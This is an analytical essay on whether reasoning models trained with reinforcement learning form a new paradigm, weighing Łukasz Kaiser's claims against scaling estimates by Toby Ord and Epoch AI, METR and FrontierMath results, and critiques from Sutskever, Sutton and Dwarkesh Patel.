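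The philosopher Toby Ord compared the curves and found that increasing the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold produced the same gain as increasing the computation for thinking 100-fold, according to AIgazine's *OpenAI's Inference Scaling Surpasses Reinforcement Learning Efficiency*. A tenfold increase in thinking therefore raised accuracy about twice as much as a tenfold increase in training. Longer thinking isn't necessarily cheaper, though, because OpenAI pays for it again on every question.

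*Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that OpenAI increased both kinds of computation by another factor of ten for o3, the next generation, and still saw clear gains. This supports Kaiser's view that reasoning could still improve, although the report comes from the company selling the model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on GPQA and two mathematics tests. The estimate comes from a curve relating pretraining computation to test scores within a family of models. Under the Chinchilla rule, a pretraining run with ten times the computation would use about 3.2 times as much text. On this estimate, the first reasoning models spared OpenAI one large step up in pretraining. That benefit is valuable, but much smaller than Kaiser's story about models with hundreds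 of trillions of parameters might suggest.

### Whether reasoning models learn from less data

When OpenAI released o1, Kaiser wrote in a launch post that reasoning models "learn from less data, generalize better". In the later interview, he put the reduction at a factor of ten, but the exact wording is uncertain. TeamDay quotes him as saying "an order of magnitude less data" in its summary of the interview and "another order of magnitude less data" on its profile page. The word "another" suggests that transformers had already made a similar saving over recurrent networks. TeamDay provides no transcript to settle the wording, and it is unclear from either version which two amounts of data Kaiser was comparing.

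The claim is easiest to defend for the problems that people supply during reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 100,000 problems of 100 tokens each, they total 10 million tokens, a millionth of a pretraining set of 10 trillion. If the model then makes 64 attempts at each problem, and each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, it generates 64 billion tokens of its own to learn from. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not said how many problems it used for o1, but they show how a process can be, in OpenAI's words, "highly data-efficient" while using a great deal of computation. In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever made the same complaint, saying that reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation on long attempts and gets relatively little learning from each.

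The claim does not hold for the total amount of data, because the model trains on the 100,000 problems in addition to the 10 trillion tokens. The jump on AIME shows how much a little more data can improve a pretrained model, but not that the 100,000 problems would have been enough without pretraining.

*LIMO* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, fine-tuned a model on just 817 worked examples and got strong results without reinforcement learning. But as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of the study, the base model had already trained on millions of mathematics examples, and the researchers had used other advanced models to select the 817 from a pool of 10 million problems. A small final training set can therefore depend on a very large amount of earlier data, and reinforcement learning is not the only method that can work with one. A fair test of Kaiser's claim would train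 two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with ordinary fine-tuning, and compare how many problems each needed to reach a given score.

Kaiser also gave an example of a model learning from very little while it answers. A colleague gave a reasoning model a mathematics paper and asked whether it could improve on the main result. After 17 minutes, the model produced a better bound. This example is closer than the AIME scores to Kaiser's mathematician with only a few papers to work from, because the model was given just one paper. But it also drew on the mathematics it had learned in training, and one success does not show how often such attempts fail.

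Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) offers a different explanation for the progress of recent models. It argues that the progress comes mainly from vast amounts of high-quality data made for particular tasks, rather than from models learning more from each example. That could be true even if each set of problems is small, because developers can keep adding sets for skills that models do not learn from the earlier ones. According to the notes to his June 2026 interview on Unsupervised Learning, Kaiser was unsure whether transformers can generalise the way people do.

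## How well has the claim held up?

Reasoning models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Kaiser expected them to do well in these fields, and in the October 2025 talk he was open about what they could not yet do.

### The limits Kaiser concedes

The main limit is the need for verifiable data, although the checking can be fairly loose. Kaiser said a verifier could decide whether a sentence means "more or less the same" as the correct one. But much of what people do has no correct answer to compare with. For example, a good talker in a bar finds something to say that suits both an old friend and a stranger, drawing on years of knowing one and an hour of knowing the other. Kaiser thought the larger questions of science were similar, because scientists often rely on intuition and on metaphors, like the snails he drew on his slides to explain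 neural networks.

Even where a correct answer exists, checking it may take too long. In a 2025 essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI gave the example of a robot arm putting a dish into a dishwasher. It is easy to see whether the arm succeeded, but one attempt can take several minutes. At three minutes an attempt, a single robot would need more than 36 years to make 64 attempts at each of 100,000 such tasks. Video editing is also slow to check, because a person has to watch the result and judge it.

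OpenAI also trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, this method can handle messier tasks but does not scale as well. By April 2026, Pachocki was discussing how to extend reinforcement learning to longer tasks and to subjects where answers are harder to check, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026).

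Kaiser's other two complaints concern hardware. Because a chain of thought is sequential, extra chips do little to speed it up. He would like models to reason in parallel, and he thinks they must learn to do this during training. The chain also takes up memory. With GPT-3's dimensions, about 17,000 tokens would fill a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, not counting the model itself. Newer designs store less for each token.

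Longer thinking does not fix every kind of mistake, either. On the MAD Podcast in November 2025, Kaiser described a first-grade dot-counting puzzle that GPT-5.1 got wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text, likely because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading.

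Kaiser's example is therefore part of a wider pattern, but by late 2026 such failures had become uncommon. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though the researchers had built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

Some researchers think reinforcement learning adds less than the scores suggest. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained to reason. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

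A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, it solves 0.2 of them on average. With 256 attempts, its chance on each problem is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, so it will probably solve all ten. Now suppose training raises the chance per attempt to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. The trained model is far more reliable, solving 7.2 problems on average with one attempt each, but its range is slightly narrower, since it can never solve more than eight.

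Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. That fits the training method, which can only reward chains of thought the model has generated.

Later experiments complicate this conclusion. Answers on AIME, the math exam for high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME however many attempts each had. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on that model's accuracy.

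In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, and on some mathematics tests the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts. The starting model had also learned from a larger reasoning model's outputs, so it was not a plain base model.

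The line between a new ability and an old one is blurred. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in ten million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will complete the proof about 35% of the time. Someone could say that the base model already had the ability, although it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it.

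Kaiser says that reasoning models need a pretrained start, so his argument doesn't require reinforcement learning to create abilities from nothing. The objection that much of their ability comes from pretraining is a bigger problem for the claim that they learn from less data.

### How far reinforcement learning can scale

In October 2025, two weeks after Kaiser's talk went online, Toby Ord argued that developers would soon run out of cheap ways to scale reinforcement learning. He had compared o1's two curves and found that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking does for the same gain. The curve for o3 followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

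Ord then estimated how much reinforcement learning would have to increase to match the gain from a whole generation of pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that a model would need to do about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same benefit. For reinforcement learning, Ord doubled the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a factor of a million.

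Early reasoning models had avoided this problem because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Ord's argument is about what happens as reinforcement learning's share of training grows. In the table, 1 is the amount of computation used for pretraining.

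| Reinforcement learning | Total computation | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase costs a developer almost nothing, but the one in the last row costs nearly the full price. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase from there would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. He expected the other leading companies to get perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

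In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Epoch AI made a milder forecast. The compute used for reinforcement learning was then growing about tenfold every few months. Epoch AI expected it to catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then slow to the same growth rate, about fourfold a year.

Kaiser said at about the same time that developers had scaled reasoning only "a little bit", while Ord put the increase so far at about a millionfold. They can both be right, because the total cost can still be modest after a millionfold increase if the starting amount was tiny. But Kaiser's remark doesn't address Ord's point, which was how much the next increase would cost.

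The factor of a million is much less certain than the table. Ord estimated it from graphs of results on one mathematics exam, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of the o1 graphs. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as longer thinking, rather than twice as many, the factor would fall from a million to about 32,000. The estimate also assumes that training methods stay the same. Kaiser expected them to improve, and a method that let models learn more from each attempt would change the slope.

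### The forecast of a sharp improvement

TeamDay quotes Kaiser as saying that AI "may actually have a very sharp improvement in the next year or two". His forecast was cautious, he did not specify how to measure the improvement, and the two years run until late 2027. Still, capabilities did not slow down in the first year, and the results were striking.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

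Progress in mathematics was just as fast. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The revision makes the comparison inexact, but it can hardly explain a gap of more than 90 points.

People at OpenAI noticed a change in their own work even earlier, around December 2025, according to Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team there that trains models after pretraining. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, The Transcript Desk quotes him as saying the company could now trust its models with a significant part of its work.

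On any ordinary reading, this is the sharp improvement that Kaiser thought possible. It is much harder to say that reinforcement learning caused it, because much else changed in the same year. OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster in early 2026. Developers also had more computation and could let models think for longer. Models had better tools for searching, running programs and correcting their own work, which all help with a task that takes a person a day.

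AI also sped up the research itself. According to the notes to Kaiser's June 2026 interview on Unsupervised Learning, he uses OpenAI's Codex every day and has seen tenfold productivity gains in his own research. If other researchers saw similar gains, some of the year's progress came from faster work on every part of a model, including pretraining.

To separate these causes, a developer would have to train several copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test them with the same tools and the same limit on thinking. The METR and FrontierMath comparisons use finished models, which differ in all these ways at once.

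Both tests also favour Kaiser's method, because a program can check the answers to FrontierMath problems and to the tasks behind METR's figure of 27 hours. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is better evidence that the gains extend beyond verifiable data.

Kaiser also expected GPUs and energy to limit the field's progress, and he did not worry about finding uses for more of them. The test scores do not show whether he was right, but the savings that Patel and Han found from better training data suggest that chips were not the only constraint.

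### One paradigm or two

Because the causes are hard to separate, pretraining and reasoning may not be two paradigms. Pachocki doubts that they are even separate stages. According to The Decoder, he said reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum" because they are "rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training". He was working on how the two kinds of training interact and how to combine them.

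Kaiser's remark about a "slider" supports the same conclusion, although he said the slider could not yet move very far. Most pretraining text, like the joke in the bar, contains nothing a checker can verify, so reinforcement learning cannot replace much of pretraining. He hoped developers would eventually start reinforcement learning from weaker base models and let it make up the difference, but said it is very hard to know where to set the boundary without real experiments.

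The two stages already exchange data. Epoch AI noted that when a reasoning model solves a problem, its chain of thought can be used as a worked example to train other models. The non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 did well on a recent AIME exam, which suggested to Epoch AI that it had been trained on such examples. If so, a model with no reasoning training of its own benefited from reinforcement learning done on another model.

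Epoch AI's essay concludes that reasoning models continue earlier innovations. Developers already had several ways to trade computation during training against computation during use, and longer chains of thought gave them another. But it also says that reinforcement learning has much more potential than human text to take models beyond human ability, because the model can find solutions that nobody has written down. This difference in how the model learns justifies calling reasoning training a new method, but "new paradigm" suggests more independence from pretraining than Kaiser's own account allows.

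### Learning as people do

The broadest objection is that neither kind of training produces a model that learns as a person does. Sutskever made this case in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He was puzzled that models score so well on tests and still fail at practical work, and he called their ability to generalise "inadequate". He suspected that reinforcement learning itself, or the way developers choose the data for it, might be partly responsible. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do.

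A month later, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that companies were building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. He argued that this practice would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that if they couldn't, human-level AI was not close.

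Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to how developers use the method. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that AI systems must keep learning from their own experience because the world is far more complex than any model or simulator. They call synthetic data, which is training data generated by models, "a big mistake". A reasoning model of the kind Kaiser describes can read a new paper and use it in its chain of thought, but this does not change the model's parameters. Unless someone saves the result or trains the model on it, the model won't have it in the next conversation.

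Kaiser agrees with much of this and makes a similar complaint with his example of self-driving cars. But he thinks reasoning models have begun to close the gap, because a strategy such as searching the web carries over to cases they weren't trained on. METR's results on hard-to-score tasks give that view some support.

Kelly and colleagues' test supports the critics. The five best models' average score fell by at least ten points, to 86%, when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. A person who understands an easy question can usually answer a close variant too, so the drop suggests that the models' grasp of some questions was less secure than their single-try scores implied.

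### The June 2026 interview

Kaiser returned to these problems in June 2026 on Unsupervised Learning. According to the episode notes, he firmly believes the current approach has come a long way but is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. The discussion moved from how transformers and people learn to the physical world and what might come after transformers.

Most of this continues Kaiser's 2025 view. In the October talk, he had already asked why people learn from so much less data than machines do, and had named arbitrary data, including data about the physical world, as the main obstacle. The June interview has a long segment on reinforcement learning beyond verifiable tasks.

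Kaiser's view may have shifted on what might replace the transformer. In October, he doubted that the solution to the bottlenecks in reasoning models lay in the architecture, and thought that how a model learns its chains of thought mattered more. If he now thinks human-like generalisation needs a different architecture, he has revised his view substantially, because better reinforcement learning on a transformer would no longer be enough. The notes record his doubt about transformers but not what he expects to replace them, so they do not establish that he has changed his mind.
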